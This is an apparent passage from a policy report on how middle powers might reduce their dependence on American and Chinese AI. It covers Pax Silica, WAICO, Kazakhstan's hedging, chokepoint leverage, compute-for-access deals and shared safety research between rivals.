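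Another reply is that countries with an advanced AI programme would have a say in any international limits. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, partly supports this. Britain had nuclear weapons and helped to negotiate the treaty, while most other countries could only decide whether to sign. But France, then the newest nuclear power, and China, which was about to become one, refused to join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Having the technology gives a country more influence in negotiations, but also more to lose by agreeing to limits.

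Members could make their own restraint more likely by promising at the start not to train anything more capable than the best public model, to admit outside evaluators, and to stop if the United States and China both stopped. A fast follower would give up very little by making these promises. A programme that was trying to overtake the leaders would probably refuse, because it would be giving up its main purpose.

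### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down, but a leader may fear that joint research will help the other side catch up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers four dangers: the research could make all AI more capable, help a rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues judge work on verification and common protocols easier to share than work on infrastructure and evaluations.

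Verification means checking a claim, such as how much compute a training run used. This teaches a rival little about building a better model. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, similarly limited what observers could learn by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its security, and a rival could hide a flaw in the checking software and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws.

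Protocols are written rules and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what all sides already know, so there is little to steal. But governments sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own companies, and a protocol that both superpowers accept may be too vague to be useful.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier if it includes computers, because a rival could use them to train its own models. Software for testing models is usually safer to share. Evaluations can require secret knowledge, especially those that test whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Some safety research also makes models more useful, as research on training them with human feedback did.

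A leading state sometimes shares safety technology with its worst enemy. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, in the early 1960s. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Grieco's k must have been very high between these two countries, but the Soviet Union gained nothing it could use in an attack.

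Chinese and American scientists already work together more than their governments do. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign authors. The two governments reached their main agreement on AI in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

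Middle powers could contribute to verification without training a frontier model. They have strong universities, and each superpower might trust a verification tool more if its rival had not built it alone. But a device that monitors an AI chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, which American companies would be reluctant to share. Some proposed devices would not require this knowledge, so countries that make no AI chips could help design and test them.

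## How pressure and offers from the United States and China affect coalitions

In the summer of 2026, governments that might have joined a shared AI programme had two other groups to consider. The United States was expanding Pax Silica, whose members cooperate on the supply chain for AI. China was founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Neither group trains a shared model, but joining one costs very little and pleases a superpower. A frontier programme could cost each member billions and annoy the United States or China.

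### What Pax Silica members sign

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the group had 25 signatories by August 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 of the 24 members at the end of June, including India, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. Canada, which attended the launch as a guest, is not among the 21 named.

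The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which have the most leverage over American chip companies, now belong to a group that Washington leads. A coalition that wanted to bargain with Washington over access to AI would need these countries.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the initiative's founding declaration. Signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to keep their networks and data centres free from control by "countries or entities of concern", which the declaration doesn't name. They plan to coordinate how they enforce rules protecting sensitive technologies. The declaration sets no budget, voting rules, penalties or procedure for leaving.

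The Pax Silica declaration promises only an effort on access. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the offer an about-turn from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era chip export regulation that the Trump administration had rescinded, and noted that the offer came with no licensing requirements "yet". Three months later, the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models made no exception for Pax Silica members, and the declaration gave them no right to object.

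Members of Pax Silica get some practical benefits. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the initiative, announced Pax Pass, a system meant to speed up shipments of AI-related goods through Panama by approving them in advance. The initiative also addresses dependence on China, which has a near-monopoly over several critical minerals and has used it to retaliate against American tariffs. A Japanese or German manufacturer therefore has good reason to want other suppliers.

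At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

### How the EU joined

France resisted EU membership of Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact, for several months. On 27 March, EU governments failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate, because France would have voted against it. Agence Europe's *Pax Silica and semi-conductors* (2026) reports that France then denied being alone, claiming that seven other countries also wanted clarification and questioned the American refusal to negotiate. French critics called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

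Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission eventually satisfied the doubters with guarantees about how the initiative would work and member states' role in it. The governments approved membership on 3 June without discussion.

France was in a weak position because Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own. If France had kept blocking the EU from signing, more governments could have followed them, and the Commission would have had less influence over the terms. Europe also makes too few advanced chips to do without American and Asian suppliers. According to The Next Web, supporters see membership as a realistic kind of sovereignty and hope to shape the rules from inside. Critics expect it to lock Europe into American technology and export controls.

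The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the US order against Anthropic was still in force. The cut-off didn't stop the EU from joining an American AI initiative, although the governments had made their decision before the cut-off. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that such cooperation will contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

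When The National asked about the restrictions on Anthropic, a State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica is based on this understanding. Helberg said that the United States was careful about releasing its most advanced models so that its friends would not get attacked. Neither the representative nor Helberg offered Pax Silica members any protection from future restrictions.

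The EU did not give up much legally by joining Pax Silica. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Commission called the declaration a political statement that is not legally binding. In the same article, Ding Chun, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that Europe might have to buy more American technology and accept American rules on its own exports. China has an interest in that argument, but French officials had made a similar one.

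### The draft letter

On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would make Pax Silica membership much more demanding (carried by the Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). The draft is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement and calls membership "a commitment" that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

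The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the government meant to send it or whether officials might change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". By 10 September there was no public evidence that Kazakhstan, the country most obviously affected, had received such a demand, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). The letter is therefore evidence that some American officials wanted to make this demand, but not that the United States has made it.

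The draft's immediate target was China's new organisation, but the text does not mention China. Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a joint effort by middle powers unconnected to China.

The draft's wording would apply to such an effort only if it were both duplicative and had conflicting expectations. The first condition would be easy to meet, because the Pax Silica declaration already encourages members to work together on "frontier foundation models". The second would depend on how the joint programme operated. A programme that used Nvidia chips, followed American export controls and kept its weights secret would probably be acceptable. If a programme published its best weights, Chinese companies could download them, and American officials could easily call that a conflict. The policy would therefore discourage open programmes more than closed ones.

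Brookings expects that Washington might threaten to attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use security relationships to discourage a middle-power coalition. Washington would not need to send a letter to apply pressure, because even an unsent draft can make governments expect such punishment, which makes joining a shared programme less attractive.

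### China's alternative

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Cameroon and all five Central Asian states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

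WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation proposed by China, appeals to governments that could never afford a frontier laboratory. It offers a country such as Ethiopia at least a seat in an international organisation. The United States opposes setting AI rules through international bodies, although Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Washington still discusses some dangers with allies. In February 2026, an American delegation in India rejected global governance of AI while offering allies "sovereign" AI technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

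The most concrete offer is training. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places over five years for people from developing countries. If only the body's other 28 founding nations shared the places equally, each would get about 36 a year. That could help a small country short of engineers, but it would not give the country its own laboratory.

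China also promotes its open-weight models as a reason to work with it. But anyone can download those models without joining WAICO, and joining does not guarantee that Chinese companies will keep publishing them. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it imposed them, a member that relied on those models could face the same kind of problem that Anthropic's foreign customers faced in June.

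The founding agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation committed to "extensive consultation and joint contribution", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua does not say how members vote, who pays or who appoints the leadership, so it is unclear how much formal control China has. China will probably have the most influence whatever the rules are, because it proposed the organisation, hosts it and has far more AI capability than any other founder.

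### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It is the only country known to have joined both.

This fits Kazakhstan's wider foreign policy, which the Belfer Center (2026) describes as "double-hedging". Kazakhstan leans towards China to protect itself from Russia, and towards the United States, the EU, Turkey, Japan and others to protect itself from both Russia and China.

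Kazakhstan has uranium and critical minerals that both the United States and China want. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). One of its mining companies also plans to produce gallium, which chipmakers use. The United States can offer Kazakhstan advanced chips and investment. In July, Kazakh organisations signed more than 70 commercial agreements with Chinese companies during President Tokayev's visit to Shanghai. The agreements covered work with Huawei, robotics and a data centre site planned for up to one gigawatt. Their stated value was over $15 billion, but such totals usually include projects that companies never build, so the real value may be much lower.

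News of the draft letter did not visibly change Kazakhstan's behaviour. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that four days later, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research together. Some weeks after that, Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure". He said Kazakhstan's approach to the issue was in line with China's, but he did not announce any plan to leave Pax Silica.

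Uzbekistan, which has joined only WAICO, also wants to deal with both sides. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, praised American chips and models but said that Chinese open models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he told a technology forum in Tashkent.

The United States could pressure Kazakhstan by refusing to replace its AI chips when they wear out or become outdated. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* gives the example of the Emirati company G42, which removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. But Pax Silica would lose access to some of the minerals it was set up to secure if Kazakhstan were expelled. An analyst quoted by RFE/RL (2026) thinks American pressure could easily backfire and doubts that Kazakhstan would choose Washington over Beijing on some issues.

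Kazakhstan's hedging gives it two foreign suppliers instead of one. It can use each supplier's offers to seek better terms from the other, as long as both want its resources and neither insists on exclusivity. A poor country without uranium or a useful location would have much less to bargain with. Hedging also doesn't create a third supplier, and every deal a country signs with Washington or Beijing gives it less reason to help fund one.

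### How allies responded to the cut-off

Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that the June order applied even to America's closest allies, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), and that it strengthened the argument for domestic AI. Building domestic AI takes time, however, and several projects that look like responses to the cut-off began before it.

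Canada and Germany launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, four months before the order, to rely less on foreign technology. Both governments were therefore worried about dependence before anyone lost access to Fable. Their ministers also signed a joint declaration of intent on AI, which can lead to projects but does not oblige either parliament to fund them.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together. He said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI to avoid a choice "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, saw the same thinking behind Carney's visit to Europe in September. That was a newspaper columnist's interpretation, and a visit is a much weaker sign of cooperation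 than a shared budget.

France and the Netherlands held a technology dialogue at the start of September. In *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the two governments promise to focus on "bankable projects, investment commitments" and stronger links between European buyers and suppliers, and they describe the meeting as a step towards a broader European effort. France, which has Mistral, had resisted Pax Silica, while the Netherlands, which has ASML, had just joined it. The two governments apparently saw no contradiction between membership in the American-led group and more European capacity.

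Britain stayed closest to the United States. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and after the June order its AI Security Institute kept testing American models, including some with their safeguards turned off. Few foreign organisations had such access. It gives Britain early warning of new dangers but depends on the cooperation of American companies and the US government.

Britain had already seen the United States link technology cooperation to other disputes. The two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI and other fields in September 2025, and the United States suspended it three months later over trade disagreements. In 2025 the British government also announced up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic companies.

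The EU opened its tender for AI gigafactories soon after the cut-off, but the plan was already 17 months old. Brookings thinks a credible middle-power effort in industrial AI alone would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Europe could borrow more, but every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget.

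| Action | What governments agreed to | Was it a response to the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada–Germany alliance, February 2026 | Cooperation, under a declaration of intent | No, it came first |
| EU joins Pax Silica, June 2026 | A non-binding declaration | No, governments approved it first |
| EU gigafactory tender, July 2026 | Up to €10 billion of public money for winning bids | No, the plan dates from 2025 |
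| Kazakhstan joins WAICO, July 2026 | Membership of a new organisation | Nothing suggests so |
| Franco-Dutch dialogue, September 2026 | Further work on joint projects | Possibly |

Only the gigafactory tender in this table comes with a large sum of public money, and none of it is for a shared model.

### What the public thinks

Governments will find it easier to fund an alternative if voters distrust the current suppliers. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

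These results suggest that many people would be more comfortable with European AI rules than with American ones, but they are weak evidence of support for a shared programme. Someone who distrusts the United States to regulate AI could still trust it not to cut off access to ChatGPT. Pew also asked its questions about a year before the cut-off, and did not ask whether people would pay taxes for a joint model.

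### Cooperation, deals and national projects

So far, fear of dependence seems to have led to more national projects and deals with the superpowers than to cooperation among middle powers, whose agreements with one another are mostly declarations. Japan and South Korea are funding their own developers, EU countries are competing for data centres, Britain relies on its ties with American laboratories, and Kazakhstan deals with both superpowers.

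One reason is that each government can get something from Washington quickly on its own. Britain gets early access to models and the Emirates get chips, while a shared programme would take years to provide either. National projects are also easier to defend at home, because the money goes to local companies and ministers can take credit for new facilities. Brookings argues that middle powers joined Pax Silica, an American group, by default because they had not built one of their own.

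But governments that join Pax Silica can still cooperate elsewhere. Brookings recommends that they work inside it on minerals and chip supplies, and outside it on models, data and public purchasing. Members are free to do both because the declaration contains no binding commitments, though the draft letter would have taken away some of that freedom.

It is also too early to conclude that the cut-off will have no effect. European governments took four years to turn Rabi's 1950 proposal into CERN, and by December 2026 less than six months had passed since the June order. The EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 will be a better test of how seriously its members take dependence on American AI. Members will have to agree on the budget unanimously, at a time when repayments on the EU's pandemic borrowing are beginning.

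## Other ways to reduce dependence

Governments may have good reasons to prefer a deal with a superpower to a joint model. A country can make a cut-off less likely, or less harmful, without training a frontier model. It can bargain for guaranteed access, control something the United States needs, buy from several suppliers, or build only the parts of AI that it can't do without.

### Four possible worlds

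In October 2026 Winter-Levy and colleagues Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil argued that the best choice for a middle power depends on how fast the best AI systems improve and on the frontier premium, which is the lead those systems have over cheap ones. Progress can be fast or slow and the premium large or small, which gives four possible worlds.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies build systems that others can't copy, partly because they have learned to block distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, pulls away from China, and has the motive and the means to restrict access to its best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

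The other worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Judging by the names, Tiered Access combines a large premium with slow progress, and a country in that world should bargain for a high tier. The last two have a small premium, so a country's position depends on how well it uses AI that everyone can get. The usefulness of open research and a joint frontier programme would vary greatly across the four worlds.

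| World | Progress | Premium | Most promising strategy | Open research | Joint frontier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply-chain leverage | Published models fall far behind | Most needed, hardest to build |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargaining for a high tier | Helps followers catch up slowly | Best chance of success |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganising quickly around AI | Very useful while someone keeps publishing | Hard to justify |
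| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Using AI more widely than competitors | Very useful | Unnecessary |

A joint frontier programme is most likely to succeed in Tiered Access, where the frontier would advance slowly and the programme would have years to catch up, as Ariane's engineers did. Its members would need it more in Chokepoint World, but the leader would be extending its lead and could refuse to sell them chips.

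A country can be in two of these worlds at once, because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in cybersecurity. A ministry that uses AI to translate letters is in something like Transform or Die, while the agency defending the ministry's network is closer to Chokepoint World.

How much it matters to be a few months behind also varies. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with a podcast on AI, that discovering a new material a few months late hardly matters if a factory needs 24 months to turn it into a product. It would matter much more if the first country to discover it could patent it, or if automated factories let the leader test and improve products faster each time.

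### Leverage from chokepoints

Winter-Levy and colleagues think supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. It is especially attractive because it doesn't depend on goodwill. An American government considering cutting off the Netherlands has to think about what ASML might stop delivering.

Chokepoints outside chipmaking can also be useful. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends looking for sectors that are needed to turn progress in AI into effects on the world. If an AI system designs a cancer drug, for example, somebody still has to test it and build a plant to make it. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work.

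Chokepoints take a long time to create. Taiwan's position in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to a commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). An 8% share would bring in money, but customers who lost Vietnam as a supplier could probably find another.

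A country can also lose a chokepoint by using it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers, according to Liu. Threatening to restrict exports is therefore more useful than restricting them. Brookings would avoid even the threat, because it could start the confrontation that middle powers want to prevent. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so Washington partly controls exports of some of the machines that its allies might withhold.

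A country can make a cut-off less likely by threatening to use its control of a chokepoint, but if the threat fails, it has no model to replace the one it loses.

### Trading data centres for access

A country without a company like ASML can offer land and electricity. Leicht calls this "compute for access". American developers lack enough computing power to serve their customers, so a host country would help them build data centres quickly. In return, its companies and citizens would get the same models as the American market, at the same time. He thinks a gigawatt of capacity, ready in one to two years, would be enough to secure a promise of such access.

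Nobody has yet signed a deal with this guarantee. The United Arab Emirates had trouble even persuading the US government to let it import the chips. A project in Norway had some of the right features, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took it over.

Leicht would rather countries sign deals with developers than with the US government, which can reopen a deal over something unrelated. In its dispute with Britain over the Technology Prosperity Deal, Washington brought up food safety standards. A developer that has invested in a foreign data centre has a reason to lobby for the host country. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* gives buyers another reason to bargain now. It argues that American leadership offers only a narrow, and probably shrinking, window to shape how AI spreads.

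But a data centre loses bargaining value quickly. At the chip density in Leicht's own plan for a joint programme, a gigawatt would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 7% of the world's stock of 17.1 million by Stanford HAI's count. If that stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the host needs 18 months to build, its share will be just over 1% when the site opens. Newer chips would raise that figure somewhat, and one developer might depend on the site far more than the industry does. Still, the host would have to keep building to remain important.

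### Factories as a bargaining chip

In a later essay, "Alliance Engine", Leicht added industry to the offer. American developers would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply data, expertise and factories. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Leicht expects that neither side could take all the profit, because each would need the other.

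Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks this would make Europe more dependent. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), she describes the result as "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". A model that helps run a manufacturer has to read its designs, customer contracts, prices and trade secrets. Caffarra doubts this information would stay in Europe, since it would pass through an American company's data centre.

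Her economic argument is that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which is the side with better alternatives. A manufacturer can choose among developers before it signs, but has few alternatives once it has rebuilt its production around one model and one cloud. The developer can then raise its price, and long-term contracts rarely hold up when circumstances change.

*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) compares this to app stores. European companies expected fair terms because the stores needed apps, but they had little leverage because there were two stores and 2 million apps.

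That comparison is apt, because a developer with a hundred industrial customers can lose any one of them without much harm. A few manufacturers would have more power than an app maker, for instance one with jet engine data that nobody else could match. Leicht has also advised countries to build software that lets them swap one model for another. That would answer part of Caffarra's objection, though deep integration with a single partner makes swapping harder.

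Caffarra wants Europe to build its own AI infrastructure, and she points out that open-weight models have become much more competitive. But European data centres would still use American chips, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

Much of the dispute is about whether manufacturers would have a credible alternative, and open research can help provide one. A manufacturer that can run a good open model on its own servers will get better terms from an American developer, even if it never switches. Leicht's deal is therefore much safer for Europe if someone keeps publishing good models.

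### Whether a promise can bind Washington

Leicht, interviewed a week after the order, called the June 2026 cut-off a "red herring" as a test of access deals. Americans had lost Fable too, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise to treat a foreign market like the American one.

This is true, but only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. When Mythos 5 came back, only American organisations got access to it at first, which was close to the discrimination Leicht's deal is supposed to prevent.

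The deal would not have covered Mythos 5, though, because Anthropic had never put it on the open market. Leicht thinks that foreign access to such models requires shared security standards, including limits on ties with China. His interviewer mentioned a Wired report that Mythos access for SK Telecom, a South Korean company US officials linked to China, had helped trigger the order. A host country might therefore have to let the US government vet its companies before they could use the models it had bargained for.

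Equal access to the public market also starts late. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that in May, a handful of American firms officially had a two-month head start with the most capable model. The EU got Anthropic's most powerful model about three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

A contract can promise the host country compensation or free it from its own obligations, but it can't make an American company disobey an American export order. The host could also threaten to cut the data centre's power, but this would hurt its own users if they relied on the same machines. That leaves lobbying, which would probably work better in a trade dispute than when security agencies think a model is dangerous.

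Leicht concedes that no deal can remove the risk of a cut-off, but he expects the United States to avoid cutting off access because doing so would ruin the reputation of American suppliers. Forethought suggests that middle powers ask for continued access in return for the help the United States needs to beat China. But the United States would need less help if it pulled far ahead, which is when its allies would most need it to keep its promise.

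The European infrastructure Caffarra proposes would, once built, be less vulnerable to a US cutoff. The US government can't switch off chips in a European-owned building, although it can block further deliveries.

### Adopting AI quickly, from several suppliers

Another strategy is to leave model-building to others and focus on using AI well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In the version from the Foundation for American Innovation, they write that these countries "have something to transform". Middle powers have working industries and bureaucracies, which the least developed countries often lack, and they don't have to spend money on a race to build the best model.

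A country benefits from an AI model only when people use it, so a six-month-old model in every hospital may well do more good than the newest one in a few laboratories. But a country that relies on AI everywhere also has more to lose if a supplier cuts off its access.

Leicht distinguishes three dangers for importers and suggests precautions for each. If a supplier raises its prices, a country needs software that works with other models. If suppliers keep scarce computing power for themselves, the country needs data centres in several places, because it cannot stockpile AI services as it can oil. For a complete cut-off, he recommends secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work and a fast follower as a fallback. He suggests that European allies could share Mistral as that fallback, which might help keep the company viable.

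The suppliers' nationality matters more than their number. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year. With three independent suppliers, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.1%. If all three are American and a single order covers them, the chance of losing all three is 10%. With one American supplier and an independent one from elsewhere, the chance of losing both is 1%. The June restrictions also reached OpenAI, so American suppliers are not independent of one another.

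A backup also has to work when a country needs it. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The tests cost little and don't commit either body to adopting the models.

This approach suits poor countries better than most because they don't need leverage to download several models, though they do need somewhere to run them. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) says that rivalry between the superpowers gives "swing countries" power, but describes even Kazakhstan, which has uranium, as in a "very precarious spot".

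### Controlling only some layers

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries build what they most need to control and keep buying the rest. They would share the expensive parts with each other, such as major training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets. Each country would decide how to adapt and use the results.

The plan concentrates on industrial AI, which runs machines and physical systems. Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, has reached a similar conclusion. She said in August that the country "probably won't win the race" in large language models but was well placed in industrial AI (*Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage*, 2026).

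China has about 2 million industrial robots in use, 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore suggests avoiding competition on price and focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers care which country's laws apply to the supplier. Abecassis and colleagues make the related argument that high-value industries won't use AI widely until they can control and rely on it, and that no supplier yet meets this need.

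Governments could create a market by making binding promises to buy from one another's suppliers. Suppose a company needs $600 million to develop a system for managing power grids. If one government promises to buy $100 million worth a year for three years, the company can't recover its costs. If three governments make the same promise, it can expect $900 million and borrow against the contracts. It can also improve the system with data from real power grids.

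Suppliers with guaranteed customers may have less reason to improve their products. Leicht warns that governments that protect national champions end up forcing weak products on their own officials and companies, citing French civil servants who struggled with a domestic substitute for Zoom. The Brookings plan reduces this risk by covering only critical sectors and allowing foreign open-weight models where they are cheap and secure. Governments could reduce it further by making the contracts conditional on performance.

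Modular sovereignty would leave its members dependent on American chips. To limit the harm if supply were cut off, Brookings suggests stockpiling chips jointly, supporting chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus, designing chips for running industrial models, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. It expects these measures to protect the most important services but not to close the gap in computing power.

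The Chatham House paper on middle powers starts from national strategies instead. It argues that a country with more control over how it uses AI can put its own people's needs first. A country that specialises would put its resources into becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. A government can start on such a strategy without waiting for nine others to agree, but it pays the full cost and may duplicate its neighbours' work.

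Liu objects to taking national control too far. No country can build every layer of AI at home, and a government that treats all foreign trade as a weakness may turn ordinary commerce into a weapon. Liu cites Japan's dispute with South Korea, but that dispute also shows that a country can reduce its dependence on a single product. Liu's argument is therefore stronger against complete self-reliance than against building a few well-chosen parts at home.

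Liu prefers small coalitions in which each country supplies something the others need. Companies from France, Israel, the United States and Sweden, for example, specialise in different parts of the supply chain for the optical components of AI chips. This spreads leverage among the members, but a coalition that includes American companies would not protect its other members from an American export order.

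### What combines with open research

Adopting AI from several suppliers works best alongside open research, because published models provide the backup and cost almost nothing to obtain. Governments pursuing modular sovereignty could also use published models and share their own research. But modular sovereignty would cost several hundred billion dollars, so few governments could fund both it and a joint frontier programme. Brookings itself thinks that cheap Chinese models weaken the case for paying to build another general-purpose model.

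Access deals need little public money if American companies pay for the data centres. If governments paid, a gigawatt would cost roughly $50 billion at the prices in Leicht's plan, far more than any shared open model has cost so far. Washington or a developer might also make access conditional on the host not funding an allied open model that stays four months behind the frontier. Leicht expects Washington to dislike such a model because terrorists would get dangerous new abilities after four months and American companies would lose customers.

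Existing chokepoints cost governments little, since the companies that control them, such as ASML, already earn a profit. Creating new ones would compete with research for money and engineers.

Middle powers can share information about cyberattacks alongside any of these strategies with little effort. They don't need a frontier model of their own to warn each other about a new security flaw. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that previous cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

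The ratings below are rough, and the one for a joint frontier programme assumes that it succeeds.

| Strategy | Public cost | Time | Protection from a cut-off | Protection from attack | Use to a state with few resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for access | Low if developers pay, about $50 billion per gigawatt if not | 1–2 years | Weak against a national-security order | Good while access lasts | Low, unless it has cheap power |
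| Chokepoint leverage | Low for existing positions, high for new ones | Immediate if it exists, decades if not | Good deterrent, but no replacement | Indirect | Low, unless it has key minerals |
| Adoption with several suppliers | Moderate | Months to a few years | Good for ordinary work, if the backup is ready | Depends on access to the best models | High |
| Modular sovereignty | Several hundred billion dollars, shared | Several years | Good in chosen sectors, until chips need replacing | Moderate | Low, unless members share the results |
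| Open research and published models | Almost nothing to use, tens of millions of dollars or more to build | Immediate to use, about 2 years to build | Good for ordinary work | Weak, since attackers get the same models | High, if it can run them |
| Joint frontier programme | $500–600 billion, shared | About 4 years | Strong, until chips need replacing | Strong | Depends on the members' terms |
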